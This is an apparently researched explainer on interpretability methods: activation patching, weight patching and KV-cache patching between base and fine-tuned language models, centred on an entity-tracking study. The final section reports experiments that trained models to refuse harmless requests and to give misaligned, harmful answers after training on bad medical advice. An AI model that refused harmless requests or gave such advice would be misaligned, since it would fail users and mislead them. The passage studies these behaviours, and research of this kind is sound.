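| Group | Llama-7B | Goat-7B | Shared with Llama | FLoat-7B | Shared with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Fetcher | 40 | 68 | 27 | 68 | 27 |
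| Position Transmitter | 7 | 28 | 6 | 29 | 7 |
| Position Detector | 20 | 40 | 16 | 40 | 15 |
| Structure Reader | 5 | 39 | 5 | 38 | 5 |

Prakash and colleagues describe the larger circuits as approximately supersets of the Llama circuit. Each contains 54 of the Llama circuit's 72 entries. Most of the missing entries are Value Fetchers, a third of which drop out. In Goat, 5 of the 13 missing Value Fetchers are listed as Position Transmitters instead. Both groups act at the last token, so these heads are still part of the circuit but have changed category.

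The study also infers from the difference in size that fine-tuning added heads to the circuit. That inference is weaker than it appears, because the search for Llama-7B's circuit started from 90 candidates and the searches in Goat and FLoat started from 200. Pruning removed 20% of the first list and 12.5% of each of the others, so the final sizes largely reflect the starting ones. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) shows how much a circuit's size can depend on such choices. It used path patching to find a circuit for handling "put" operations in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. An automatic cutoff gave 33 heads, which reproduced the model's performance poorly, so the search continued one head per group at a time until the circuit reached 90% of the model's accuracy, with 41 heads.

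Llama-7B scores 0.77 when restricted to the Goat circuit, which is also some evidence that the additional heads were useful before fine-tuning. A fairer comparison would use the same number of candidates and the same accuracy target when searching each model.

### Copying heads into Llama-7B

In the cross-model patch, Prakash and colleagues copied activations from Goat or FLoat into Llama-7B, one group of heads at a time, using the 175-head circuits. For the three groups whose role they understood, they ran DCM again in the fine-tuned model and copied only the heads that carried the group's main kind of information. These were 56 Value Fetchers, 15 Position Transmitters and 18 Position Detectors in Goat, and 60, 13 and 22 respectively in FLoat. They copied all the Structure Readers, 39 heads from Goat and 38 from FLoat.

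Copying only the Value Fetchers' activations from either fine-tuned model brought Llama-7B up to that model's accuracy, a recovery fraction of about 1. Copying the Position Transmitters' activations recovered a substantial part of the gain, but not all of it. These are the only two groups with a reported improvement over the unpatched base model. Llama-7B's later layers could evidently use the copied activations, at least for these heads and this task.

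Prakash and colleagues interpret the Value Fetcher result as evidence that these heads carry an enhanced representation of the right object in the fine-tuned models. They attribute the Position Transmitter result to better information about the object's position. The two could be closely linked, because if Goat's Value Fetchers attend to "drum" more often when "drum" is right, their outputs will also contain the right object more often, even if the model represents a drum in the same way. Patching the Position Transmitters recovers part of the gain, which suggests that some of it comes from better attention, since those heads affect the Value Fetchers' queries. Patching only attention weights or only values would separate the two explanations, but Prakash and colleagues patch whole head outputs. The Value Fetcher result also doesn't show that training changed those heads' own weights, because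 their outputs also depend on the fine-tuned layers below.

The study speculates that the improvement comes from both the heads that the circuits share and the additional ones. Its patch can't separate these contributions because it uses the larger circuits, which include both old and new heads. Patching each set separately would show how much it contributes. Of Goat's 68 Value Fetchers, 27 were already Value Fetchers in Llama-7B. The location of the new ones also matters, because nine of Goat's Value Fetchers are in the last layer, where Llama-7B's circuit has none. Their output passes through only one more MLP block before the final normalisation and output matrix, so the base model has little computation left to do.

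### Comparisons the study does not report

Prakash and colleagues report random baselines for their circuits but none for the cross-model patch, which makes the full recovery harder to interpret. Copying 56 arbitrary heads from the same layers of Goat might also raise Llama-7B's accuracy. The Value Fetchers' advantage over the Position Transmitters is also hard to interpret, because the first group has 56 heads and the second has 15. Patching random sets of each size, drawn from matching layers, would show how much of the difference is due to the number of heads.

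They also don't report a reverse patch, in which Llama-7B's Value Fetcher outputs would replace those in Goat or FLoat. The nearest evidence comes from knockouts. FLoat still scored 0.51 with all 68 of its Value Fetchers disabled, and Goat scored 0.41 without its 68, while Llama-7B fell to 0.19 without its 40. The fine-tuned models evidently have other heads that can supply the object, or backup heads that take over. So although the outputs of the Value Fetchers are enough to lift the base model to 0.82, the fine-tuned models can still do part of the task without these heads.

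Prakash and colleagues did not patch activations from Vicuna, which is reasonable given its one-point gap. They also do not specify whether they copied each head's output before or after the output projection, which could matter for FLoat because full fine-tuning can change the projection matrix. They have released their code, including a notebook for the patching experiment, so other researchers could add most of these comparisons without repeating the circuit search.

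Prakash and colleagues point out that they examined one task and three fine-tuned models, and that more tasks and models are needed to learn whether fine-tuning typically preserves a mechanism in this way. The evidence about gains is narrower, because only two of the three models improved noticeably, and both were trained from the same base model on the same arithmetic data.

### Does training on mathematics improve entity tracking?

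*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested how general the benefit of arithmetic training is. It used the original box task, which describes seven boxes and then lists 1 to 12 operations, such as moving an object from one box to another. The prompt includes two worked examples, and the model has to list the contents of every box.

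FLoat's gain over Llama-7B disappeared on this task. Its overall accuracy was 27.55%, slightly below Llama-7B's 28.67%. For boxes changed by at least one operation, FLoat scored 5.85% and Llama-7B 4.34%, and neither did better than a baseline that guesses among objects mentioned together with the box. For boxes that no operation had changed, FLoat was clearly worse, scoring 89.33% to Llama-7B's 97.93%.

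The untouched boxes are the closest match to the task in the patching study, and the base model is nearly perfect on them. The wording probably explains much of this, because in the original task the answer repeats a phrase from the description and the model can answer by copying. Prakash and colleagues removed that shortcut. FLoat's advantage appears when the model has to connect a label in one sentence pattern with the same label in another. The prompts differ in other ways too (the original includes worked examples and boxes with several objects), so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Kim and colleagues note that their figures shouldn't be expected to match those of a modified task.

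This doesn't undermine the patching result, because the 16-point gap exists on the prompts used for the patch, but it does limit what we can call the ability that the patch located. "Finding an object from its box label when the sentence order varies" fits the evidence better than "entity tracking", which also includes keeping up with changes.

Other models trained on mathematics showed no consistent benefit either. OpenMathMistral, a version of Mistral trained on worked solutions to math problems, did worse than Mistral in most cases. Llemma 34B, a version of Code Llama with further training on mathematics, scored 47.86% on boxes changed by at least one operation, compared with Code Llama's 45.46%.

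In Kim and colleagues' tests, training on computer code was more effective than training on mathematics. It clearly improved the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but the gains for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and for Gemma were small. Training for conversation and instruction-following usually helped base models a little and had mixed effects on models already trained on code. These comparisons do not fully isolate the effect of subject matter, because the code models had far more additional data than OpenMathMistral (500 billion tokens for Code Llama, against a 1.5-gigabyte dataset) and the mathematical datasets differed in format.

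The box task may exaggerate how much special training a model needs to track entities. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) replaced lists of boxes and operations with naturalistic stories. Pythia 410M, a 410-million-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens of mostly ordinary language, could already track entities in them. The paper suggests that earlier tests seemed to require larger models and code training because of their procedural style. If so, a gain on the box task may partly reflect better handling of that style.

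### Is position the whole mechanism?

The circuit in Llama-7B is thought to identify the position of the queried box, say third, and then retrieve the third object. To determine more exactly what "third" means, Prakash and colleagues changed the alternate prompt, patched the Position Transmitters from it, and counted how often the patched model named the object at the matching place in the original list.

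Adding filler text before the list gave 0.35, and removing the commas gave 0.38. Adding another box and object at the start lowered the figure to 0.25, and mentioning three extra boxes just before the relevant clause lowered it to 0.20. The figure was 0.16 when the relevant clause put the box before its object, and 0.18 when the clause stated that the object was *not* in the box. The heads therefore do not seem to store a simple count of tokens. The study tentatively suggests that the model numbers the box-object pairs from the start of the prompt and also tracks how each pair is related.

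Even the best of these figures leaves more than 60% of the cases unexplained. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, cite this study as one of two that found a positional mechanism in lists of seven items but could predict the model's behaviour from it only poorly. They tested longer lists in nine newer models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and found that the models combine three ways of retrieving an item:

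- The *positional* mechanism looks for the item in a given place in the list, such as the third pair.
- The *lexical* mechanism looks for the item stored with the word in the question.
- The *reflexive* mechanism uses a pointer to the answer's own token, which an earlier step has already retrieved.

To separate the three mechanisms, they built pairs of prompts in which each mechanism predicts a different answer, then patched the residual stream at the last token from one prompt into the other. When the list had 20 groups of items, position controlled the answer of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model if the relevant group was at the beginning or the end. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many of the others were items near the right place. Position there seems to give an approximate location that the other two mechanisms make more precise.

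Gur-Arieh and colleagues express the combination as a formula for the logit of the item in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

The indices $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three mechanisms point to. The first term is a bell curve centered on $i_P$, whose width $\sigma$ depends on position in the list, and the other two terms each add weight to a single item. The formula's similarity to the Gemma model's output distribution averaged 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that used only an exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 scored by a uniform distribution.

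The reflexive mechanism is especially relevant to the box task because of the task's word order. In "the drum is in Box V", the object comes before the label, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the model can't store the label at "drum". The lexical mechanism needs that stored label, so it is unavailable. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this pattern in the Gemma model when the answer was the first item of its group. Removing the lexical term from their formula lowered the score only from 0.95 to 0.94, while removing the reflexive term lowered it to 0.69.

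The three desiderata in the Llama-7B study could not have detected such a pointer. Their alternate prompts use different objects from the original ones, so a pointer to "bell" would have no effect in an original prompt that doesn't contain "bell". Some of the Position Transmitters may therefore carry pointers as well as positions. In the cross-model patch, both models read the same prompt, so a pointer copied from Goat would work normally in Llama-7B. The partial recovery from those heads could come from better positions, better pointers or both. The newer study did not include Llama-7B, and position may matter more with seven boxes than with 20. Rerunning DCM with prompt pairs that contain the same objects in a different order would test whether Llama-7B uses these pointers and whether arithmetic training improved them.

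## What an improvement after patching shows

Copying the Value Fetchers' activations from either arithmetic model into Llama-7B raised its accuracy on the box task from 0.66 to about 0.82. A result like this shows only that, on the prompts tested, the fine-tuned activations at the patched site are enough to raise the base model's score when the base model does the rest of the computation.

This conclusion depends on the prompts, since FLoat's advantage vanished when the boxes were described in the original wording. Patching also doesn't show that the Value Fetchers are needed, only that their activations are enough, because FLoat still scored 0.51 with those heads disabled. And Llama-7B supplied all the MLP blocks, the other heads and the output matrix, so the same vectors might do nothing in a base model with weaker late layers.

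Stronger claims, such as that training put the gain in the patched heads or that the gain came from improving the old mechanism, need further evidence.

### Carrying a gain and originating it

Take a network with two weights and no other parts. The first component computes $h = a x$ and the second computes $y = b h$, so

$$y = b \cdot a \cdot x$$

The input is $x = 1$, and a higher $y$ is better. In the base model $a = b = 1$, so $y = 1$. Fine-tuning changes only $a$, to 2, and the output becomes 2. We can now copy one thing at a time into the base model:

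| Copied from the fine-tuned model | Output | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of the first component ($h$) | 2 | 100% |
| Activation of the second component ($y$) | 2 | 100% |
| Weight $a$ | 2 | 100% |
| Weight $b$ | 1 | 0% |

Patching in the second component's activation recovers the whole gain, even though fine-tuning never changed $b$. The second component carries a gain that originates in the first.

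In a real network a component can do both. Let $u$ be the input that reaches the component and $f$ the function it computes, with subscripts $B$ and $F$ for the base and fine-tuned models. The difference between the two activations is then

$$f_F(u_F) - f_B(u_B) = \big[f_F(u_B) - f_B(u_B)\big] + \big[f_F(u_F) - f_F(u_B)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the component's new weights when it receives the base model's input. The second is the effect of the change in input. An activation patch introduces both effects, while copying the component's weights introduces only the first.

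The second bracket could be large for the Value Fetchers because they are in layers 11 to 31 of Goat, so even the earliest of them receives a residual stream that eleven fine-tuned layers have already altered. Patching the Position Transmitters recovers part of the gain, which also suggests that some of it exists before the Value Fetchers compute anything. How much the Value Fetchers' own new weights add is unknown.

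Sun and colleagues also patch activations between models on the same input. They take a large effect as evidence that a component restores or routes a signal, but not that training wrote the new behaviour into that component's weights. The model trained to give bad medical advice illustrates the difference, since its most altered weights were not the effective sites.

Finding a carrier is enough to monitor or alter the behaviour while the model runs, but undoing the training, or moving the skill into another model by editing weights, requires finding the origin.

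### A higher score without transferred information

If the base model's own activation was doing harm, removing it may raise the score whatever replaces it.

Prakash and colleagues mean-ablated every head in Llama-7B outside the 175-head circuit found in Goat, and accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.77. The same procedure raised Vicuna's accuracy from 0.67 to 0.76. Goat was used only to choose the heads, and neither run included activations from an arithmetic model. If the 11-point rise in Llama-7B had followed a patch from Goat, it would have counted as a recovery fraction of 0.69. Random circuits scored 0.00 in both models, so the effect depends on which heads remain active. Prakash and colleagues tentatively attribute it to negative heads in Llama-7B, which work against the right object.

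Replacing the patched activations with their averages over many prompts separates removal from transfer. If $F_{\text{mean}}$ is the base model's score with its own average activations at the patched site, then

$$F_{\text{patched}} - F_{\text{base}} = (F_{\text{mean}} - F_{\text{base}}) + (F_{\text{patched}} - F_{\text{mean}})$$

Suppose patching in fine-tuned activations raises the base model's score from 0.66 to 0.78, and patching in averages instead raises it to 0.75. Removing the base model's own activations then accounts for 9 of the 12 points, and the fine-tuned activations add only 3.

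Removing the base model's own activations is unlikely to explain the whole Value Fetcher result, because disabling Llama-7B's own 40 Value Fetchers cuts its accuracy to 0.19. But only 27 of the 68 Goat Value Fetchers that were patched are also Value Fetchers in Llama-7B, and some of the other 41 could be heads that hurt the base model. Replacing the activations of exactly the patched heads with their mean values would test this.

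Several other replacements are worth testing at the same site. Each one preserves some features of the real patch and drops others:

| Replacement | If the score rises as much as with the real patch |
|---|---|
| Base model's mean activation | Removing the base activation is enough |
| Fine-tuned model's mean activation | A constant shift is enough, with no information about the prompt |
| Base activation, rescaled to the fine-tuned one's length | A stronger signal in the old direction is enough |
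| Fine-tuned activation from another prompt | The content of the activation doesn't matter |

Patching random sets of heads is another control, which the Llama-7B experiment lacked. The random heads need to come from the same layers as the real set, because the fine-tuned residual stream may already contain most of the gain by layer 25, and many heads there could pass it on. If random sets from those layers work equally well, the experiment has identified a depth at which the gain is available rather than a special group of heads. Sun and colleagues include randomly selected components for comparison in their ablation and restoration tests.

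Activations from another prompt are probably the most informative control, because they let the experimenter predict a particular wrong answer. Suppose the correct answer to the original prompt is "drum", and the experimenter copies in Value Fetcher activations that Goat computed for a prompt whose answer is "spoon". If those heads carry the object, Llama-7B should now tend to answer "spoon". For the Position Transmitters, the other prompt could use different objects and letters but ask about a box in the same position. If these heads carry position, the improvement should survive. If the other prompt instead asks about the fifth box, the answer should shift to the fifth object in the original list. Prakash and colleagues used prompt pairs like these only within single models.

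### Why recovery fractions need not sum to one

In the two-weight network, patching either activation recovers 100% of the gain, so the two fractions sum to 200%. The sum counts the same gain twice because the second activation already contains the effect of the first.

Redundancy can also make the recovered fractions sum to more than 100%. Suppose the right answer trails by 1 logit in the base model, and two heads in the fine-tuned model each independently add 1.5 logits to it. Patching in either head alone corrects the answer, so each recovers 100% of the accuracy gain, for a total of 200%. Measured by logit margin, each recovers half of the 3-logit gain and the total is 100%, so this kind of redundancy depends partly on the metric.

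The fractions can also sum to much less than one. Sun and colleagues describe a set of early neurons for which no single neuron accounts for instruction-following, but removing them all together makes it collapse abruptly. If such neurons were tested individually, nearly all of them would look unimportant.

To distinguish serial dependence from redundancy, the experimenter can patch the earlier component while holding the later one at its base-model activation. If the improvement disappears, the earlier component was acting through the later one; if it remains, there is another route to the output. On the box task, the fractions for the Value Fetchers and the Position Transmitters add up to more than one. The Position Transmitters feed the Value Fetchers, so the sum probably counts some of the improvement twice. Patching the Position Transmitters while holding the Value Fetchers at their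 base-model activations would test this.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, makes the shares sum to one by averaging what each component adds over every order in which the components could be patched. In the two-weight network, it gives each activation 50%, so half the credit goes to a component that fine-tuning left unchanged.

### A stronger old mechanism or a readable new one

Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhanced a mechanism that Llama-7B already had. Full recovery from the Value Fetchers fits this view, but it could also occur if arithmetic training had taught Goat an entirely new way to find the object. If the new procedure ended with heads writing "drum" into the residual stream at the last token, the patch would still recover the whole gain, because Llama-7B's later layers can already turn a representation of "drum" into the word "drum".

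The closer a patch is to the output, the less it reveals about how the fine-tuned model reached its answer. Patching the Position Transmitters therefore gives better evidence of a shared mechanism, even though it recovers less of the improvement. After this patch, Llama-7B still has to find the object with its own Value Fetchers, so the copied signal must be in a form that those heads can use.

Even this only shows that Llama-7B can use Goat's signal. Goat could have computed the signal in a new way, and only 6 of the 28 Position Transmitters in Goat's circuit have the same role in Llama-7B's circuit. The evidence that fine-tuning enhanced an existing mechanism comes more from the earlier tests of overlap and function within each model than from the cross-model patch.

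### Copying a component's weights

To find where a gain originates, an experimenter can copy weights and let the base model compute its own activations. Sun and colleagues call this Weight Patching. For a component $c$ they define a parameter slice $\Theta^{(c)}$, which is the set of weights that belong to it, and replace only that slice in the base model. The score of the component is

$$E_w(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F\big(M_B^{\,\Theta^{(c)} \leftarrow F}, x\big) - F(M_B, x)}{F(M_F, x) - F(M_B, x)}\right]$$

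where $M_B$ and $M_F$ are the base and fine-tuned models, and $F(M,x)$ is the score. This is a recovery fraction averaged over inputs. Their main score is the similarity to an instruction direction described earlier.

The slice for an attention head contains its query matrix $W_Q$ and output matrix $W_O$. It leaves out the key and value matrices, which heads share under grouped-query attention. The slice for an MLP neuron contains its gate and up-projection columns, which determine how strongly the neuron responds to an input, and its down-projection row, which determines what the neuron adds to the residual stream.

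Testing every neuron exactly is slow because there are so many. Llama-3.2-3B has 672 heads but 229,376 neurons, and its neuron-level analysis took about 25 hours on three graphics cards. For Llama-2-13B, it took more than 20 days. The first-order approximation introduced earlier, which multiplies each weight's change by the gradient of the score, cut these times to 6 and 28 seconds. However, it was less accurate for larger models. Its top 1,000 neurons included 80% of the exact top 1,000 in the 3B model, 53% in an 8B model and 49% in the 13B model. The gradient describes small changes around the base model, so the approximation can miss neurons whose effect appears only after a large change.

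Sun and colleagues compared both kinds of patching on pairs of base and instruction-tuned Llama models. With the instruction to answer in capitals, activation patching mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers. Weight Patching shifted toward neurons in shallow layers, and the two rankings overlapped little. The study interprets this as a hierarchy:

1. Shallow neurons hold much of the weight change that forms the instruction signal.
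2. Middle-layer heads collect the signal and route it onward.
3. Later neurons turn it into the required output.

Ablation and restoration tests support this. Disabling a few of the middle-layer heads sharply reduced performance, but copying those heads' weights into the base model recovered little, while copying the shallow neurons' weights recovered much more. The comparison slightly favours the neurons, because the study chose them by what their weights could do and then tested them by copying weights. But it shows that the heads identified by activation patching depend on changes elsewhere in the model, as expected if they carry an improvement that originates there.

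A further test traced the signal back from each of the top 20 heads found by activation patching. The study computed which change in the head's input would most increase the score, then looked for earlier neurons whose weight changes push the input that way. In Llama-3.2-3B, the overlap between these neurons and those found by Weight Patching averaged 0.35 over the 20 heads and six instructions, and 0.54 for the best-matching head. The figures for the larger models were almost the same. The overlap is far above chance, but some agreement is built into the method because both neuron rankings multiply the same weight changes by gradients derived from the same score.

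In the study, restoring the top 2,000 shallow neurons for one instruction usually produced the strongest recovery on that instruction, with some recovery on others. This pattern would not appear if copying any fine-tuned weights simply improved the model in general.

### Choosing the weights token by token

Weight Patching changes a component at every token position at once. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, choose weights separately for each position. For component $c$ at token $t$, a switch $\gamma_c(t)$ selects the version:

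$$\tilde\theta_c(t) = \begin{cases} \theta_c^{\text{base}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 0 \\ \theta_c^{\text{fine-tuned}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 1 \end{cases}$$

The software processes one token with the chosen mixture of weights, adds the resulting keys and values to the KV cache, restores the base weights and moves to the next token. Later tokens attend to the cached keys and values regardless of which weights produced them.

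Weight grafting addresses a problem with activation patching. Copying the base model's residual stream into the fine-tuned model at the last token may erase information that determines what the model retrieves from earlier tokens, if the layer is early, or information it has already retrieved, if the layer is late. The score falls in both cases, so the experimenter can't tell whether the patched site was extracting new information or passing on old information. Weight grafting leaves the incoming stream in place and changes the weights that process it.

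This objection is strongest against patches of the whole residual stream. Patching one head's output replaces only one term in the running sum, so it erases much less. But that output depends on earlier layers as well as the head's own weights, so we still can't tell from an improvement where the gain originated.

Nief and colleagues used the method to study how models retrieve facts learned in fine-tuning. They trained four small models, with 1.2 to 2.8 billion parameters, on invented films with real actors. Each model then had to complete a prompt such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". They counted an answer as correct if the right first token was among the model's five most likely predictions.

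Using fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token nearly reproduced the full fine-tuned performance. Using them everywhere *except* those positions gave almost zero, like the base model. The study identifies two routes:

- *Enrichment*: the fine-tuned weights add information about the co-star while processing the actor's name, and the base weights can extract it later.
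- *Recall*: the base weights process the name, and the fine-tuned weights retrieve the co-star at the last token.

Sometimes one route alone was enough. Recall was much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, while enrichment seemed strongest in GPT-2 XL. GPT-2 XL also did fairly well with fine-tuned weights everywhere but the last token, so other positions may be able to extract the fact and pass it on. Searching for a single place where the model "stores" the co-star would therefore have missed part of how the model produces the answer.

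The top-five measure overstates how well each route would work in ordinary use. In one example, Gemma with only the last token grafted gave "John" a probability of 90% and the correct "Uta" 0.8%, but the answer counted as correct because "Uta" ranked fifth. The overall pattern was the same with stricter cutoffs, but the separate routes were weaker. They were also weaker after gentler fine-tuning, and when Gemma was trained on Wikipedia articles about 20 recent films.

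To divide the recall route into components, Nief and colleagues trained two versions of a model. The *relation model* was trained on each pair of actors in both orders, and the *task model* only on the order opposite to the one tested. Language models that learn "A starred with B" often fail to learn "B starred with A", so the task model learned the form of the task but not the tested facts. In Gemma and Llama 3, copying $W_O$ and the MLP weights from the relation model into the task model at the last token worked nearly as well as copying the attention weights too. Most of the effect came from the last quarter of the layers. Copying the MLP weights without $W_O$ reduced top-five accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama 3.

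When the receiver was the original pretrained model, it needed the task model's attention weights at the actor's name and at the last token, in addition to these late weights. The task model had never learned the tested facts, but the late layers could not retrieve those facts properly without its attention weights. A weight change can therefore be essential to a gain even if it doesn't contain the knowledge gained.

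These late weights contrast with the shallow neurons in Sun and colleagues' study. The two studies used different tasks, scores and units, so their results don't contradict each other, but together they count against treating either early or late layers as the general source of fine-tuning gains.

### What copying weights leaves open

A weight copied alone has to work with base-model weights that weren't trained with it. In the two-weight network, suppose fine-tuning had changed $a$ to −2 and $b$ to −1. The fine-tuned output is still 2, but copying $a$ alone gives −2 and copying $b$ alone gives −1. Their recovery fractions are −300% and −200%, but copying both recovers 100%, because each new weight works only with the other's new value. A poor result from copying one component's weights therefore can't show that its change was unimportant.

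The fractions of the gain recovered by individual weights also need not sum to one. If fine-tuning sets both $a$ and $b$ to 2, the output rises from 1 to 4, and each weight alone recovers a third of the gain. The remaining third appears only when both weights have their fine-tuned values.

An improvement after patching shows that the copied weights are sufficient in that base model, but other weights might produce the same behaviour. Nief and colleagues cite research suggesting that edits in many places in a language model can change the same fact. The result also depends on the choice of slice. Sun and colleagues leave out keys and values, so a head that improved only through those weights would score zero. There are far too many combinations of layers, components and positions to test them all, so a search can easily miss a route. Nief and colleagues also found that some grafts moved most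 of the probability to common words such as "the", perhaps because the mixed weights left the model uncertain.

The missing experiment for the Value Fetchers is fairly simple. Heads in Llama-7B don't share keys and values, so an experimenter could copy all four attention matrices of FLoat's 60 patched Value Fetchers into the base model. If accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.82, those heads' own weight changes would be enough to produce the gain. If it stayed at 0.66, the heads might only be passing on an improvement made in earlier layers, or their new weights might help only when they receive input from the fine-tuned model. Giving FLoat the base weights for the same heads would help distinguish these two explanations. If FLoat kept its full score, it would not need the weight changes in those heads.

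## What changes when the patch runs from the base model into the fine-tuned one

All the cross-model patches in the box experiment were forward patches. A forward patch tests *sufficiency*, meaning whether the fine-tuned activations at one site are enough to produce the gain when the base model computes everything else. A reverse patch puts the base model's activations at that site in the fine-tuned model to test *reliance*, meaning whether the fine-tuned model loses the gain. The two tests can give different results for the same site.

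The recovery fraction has a counterpart for reverse patches, which we can call the *removal fraction*:

$$\delta = \frac{F_{\text{fine-tuned}} - F_{\text{patched}}}{F_{\text{fine-tuned}} - F_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $F_{\text{patched}}$ is the score of the patched fine-tuned model. Suppose copying Llama-7B's Value Fetcher outputs into Goat lowered Goat's accuracy from 0.82 to 0.70. The patch would remove 0.12 of Goat's 0.16 gain over Llama-7B, so $\delta$ would be 0.75.

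A reverse patch removes less than a knockout does. FLoat scored 0.51 with its Value Fetchers disabled, below Llama-7B's 0.66, so the knockout also destroyed ability the model had before its arithmetic training. Base-model activations should preserve that ability if the fine-tuned model can use them. Sun and colleagues patched activations into the base model but tested dependence by disabling heads, so the drops they measured may also include the loss of older ability.

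### Four possible outcomes

Running both patches at one site gives four possible outcomes:

| | Reverse patch removes the gain | Reverse patch leaves the gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Forward patch recovers the gain** | The site carries the gain, and the fine-tuned model has no substitute for it | *Redundancy*: the site is enough, but so is another route |
| **Forward patch does not recover the gain** | *Joint dependence*: the gain needs this site together with a change elsewhere | The gain probably lies elsewhere |

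Heimersheim and Nanda explain redundancy and joint dependence with logic gates. They discuss patches between two prompts, but the reasoning also applies to two models. Suppose fine-tuning improved components A and B, and the model answers correctly only when both are improved, as in an AND gate. A forward patch of A alone does nothing, because B is still in its base state, while a reverse patch of A removes the gain. With an OR gate, where either improvement is enough, a forward patch of A recovers the full gain and a reverse patch of A removes none of it.

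A search with only forward patches can miss components that work together, and one with only reverse patches can miss components that have backups. Heimersheim and Nanda note that real transformers contain both structures. An attention head that depends on an earlier one behaves like an AND gate, and backup heads behave like an OR gate.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, copying sixteen directions of the fine-tuned model's layer-18 activations into the base model brought it to 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. These directions are nearly sufficient, but only a reverse patch could show whether the fine-tuned model relies on them. The Fourier-plane coordinates had almost no effect when copied into the base model, but they could still be necessary in combination with something else.

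Even a site that fails both tests may contribute to the gain. In the earlier example, three heads each add 0.6 to the logit margin of an answer that trails by 1 in the base model. Copying one head's fine-tuned activation into the base model leaves the answer wrong. Copying one head's base activation into the fine-tuned model leaves it right, because the other two heads still add 1.2. Accuracy therefore shows no effect for any single head in either direction, even though each accounts for a third of the change in the margin.

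A drop in score after a reverse patch needs more controls than a rise after a forward patch, because almost any disturbance can lower a model's score. Useful controls include patching random sites, measuring performance on an unrelated task, and checking whether the patched model answers as the base model would or produces broken text.

### Why neither direction gives the true share

The two patches can differ even when every component behaves perfectly regularly. Take the two-weight network $y = b \cdot a \cdot x$ again, with $x = 1$ and $h = ax$ as the activation of its first stage. If fine-tuning raises both $a$ and $b$ from 1 to 2, the output rises from 1 to 4, a gain of 3. There are four ways to combine the stages:

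| First stage | Second stage | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | 2 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | 2 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | 4 |

A forward patch of $h$ (second row) raises the output from 1 to 2, recovering one third of the gain. A reverse patch of $h$ (third row) lowers the output from 4 to 2, removing two thirds of the gain. The two patches therefore give different estimates of how much of the gain comes from the first stage.

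With subscripts $B$ and $F$ for the base and fine-tuned values, the two effects are

$$\text{forward: } (a_F - a_B)\,b_B \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } (a_F - a_B)\,b_F$$

The forward and reverse patches measure the same change in the first stage, but the second stage multiplies it by 1 in the base model and by 2 in the fine-tuned model. The measured effects therefore differ by $(a_F - a_B)(b_F - b_B)$, which equals 1. This part of the gain appears only when both stages have changed, and only the reverse patch attributes it to the first stage.

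The change to $b$ likewise adds 1 to the base model's output, and removing it from the fine-tuned model lowers the output by 2. The forward shares of the two changes sum to two thirds, and the reverse shares sum to four thirds. Neither share is the true one, because no experiment can assign the joint part to a single stage. The Shapley value would split the joint part equally, but that is a rule for dividing credit, not a fact about the network.

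The disagreement also depends on the scale of the score. If we measure $\log_2 y$ instead of $y$, the base model scores 0, both mixed runs score 1 and the fine-tuned model scores 2. Each patch then accounts for half of the gain, because the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Conversely, components of a language model whose contributions add in the logits can seem to interact when the experimenter measures accuracy. An experimenter who finds a large difference between the two directions should check whether it persists in the logit margin before calling it joint dependence.

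The table also shows what the second stage's change can achieve alone, because the reverse patch of $h$ combines the base model's first stage with the fine-tuned second stage. That change recovers one third of the gain, and the removal fraction for the first stage is the remaining two thirds. These two fractions sum to one whenever a patch divides the whole computation into two parts, such as storing the prompt and generating the answer.

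### Patching the KV cache in both directions

Loos and Eberle used this division to study where fine-tuned behaviour arises. They used LoRA to train three instruction-tuned base models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B) on 12 tasks each. They then had either the base or the fine-tuned model generate an answer while reading the other's KV cache.

The tasks fall into three classes:

- *Conventions* concern the form of the response. The models learned to answer in German, to write only in lowercase, to refuse harmless requests, or to reason step by step when told to give only the final number.
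- *Dispositions* concern general tendencies. Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports made models give harmful answers on other subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A fourth dataset taught models to endorse false claims.
- *Capabilities* require information that is in the training data but not in the prompt. The models learned to convert shipping records to JSON in a house style, to parse sentences with a fixed set of labels, and to transcribe Georgian and Hungarian words into phonetic symbols.

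The patches came in three sizes. The smallest replaced the cached keys and values for every prompt token except the last. The next also covered the last prompt token, and the largest covered the generated tokens as well. With the largest patch, the receiving model uses its own weights only for the token it is currently processing, and everything it reads from earlier positions comes from the source model. Each reported rate combines 860 to 3,000 sampled answers.

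In forward patches, most conventions transferred well. Lowercase writing on Qwen2.5 transferred least, at about 48%. Dispositions also transferred substantially once the patch included the last prompt token or the generated tokens. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers to 7.2% of the test questions, compared with 0.0% for the base model. With the fine-tuned model's full cache, the base model's rate rose to 4.8%, a recovery fraction of two thirds. JSON extraction and sentence parsing did not transfer, and the phonetic tasks transferred only partially.

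Reverse patches mostly gave results that matched those of the forward patches. Conventions and dispositions largely disappeared when the fine-tuned model used the base model's cache, although removing the tendency to endorse false claims generally required wider coverage. Capabilities mostly survived, but JSON extraction and parsing got worse when the patch also covered the generated tokens.

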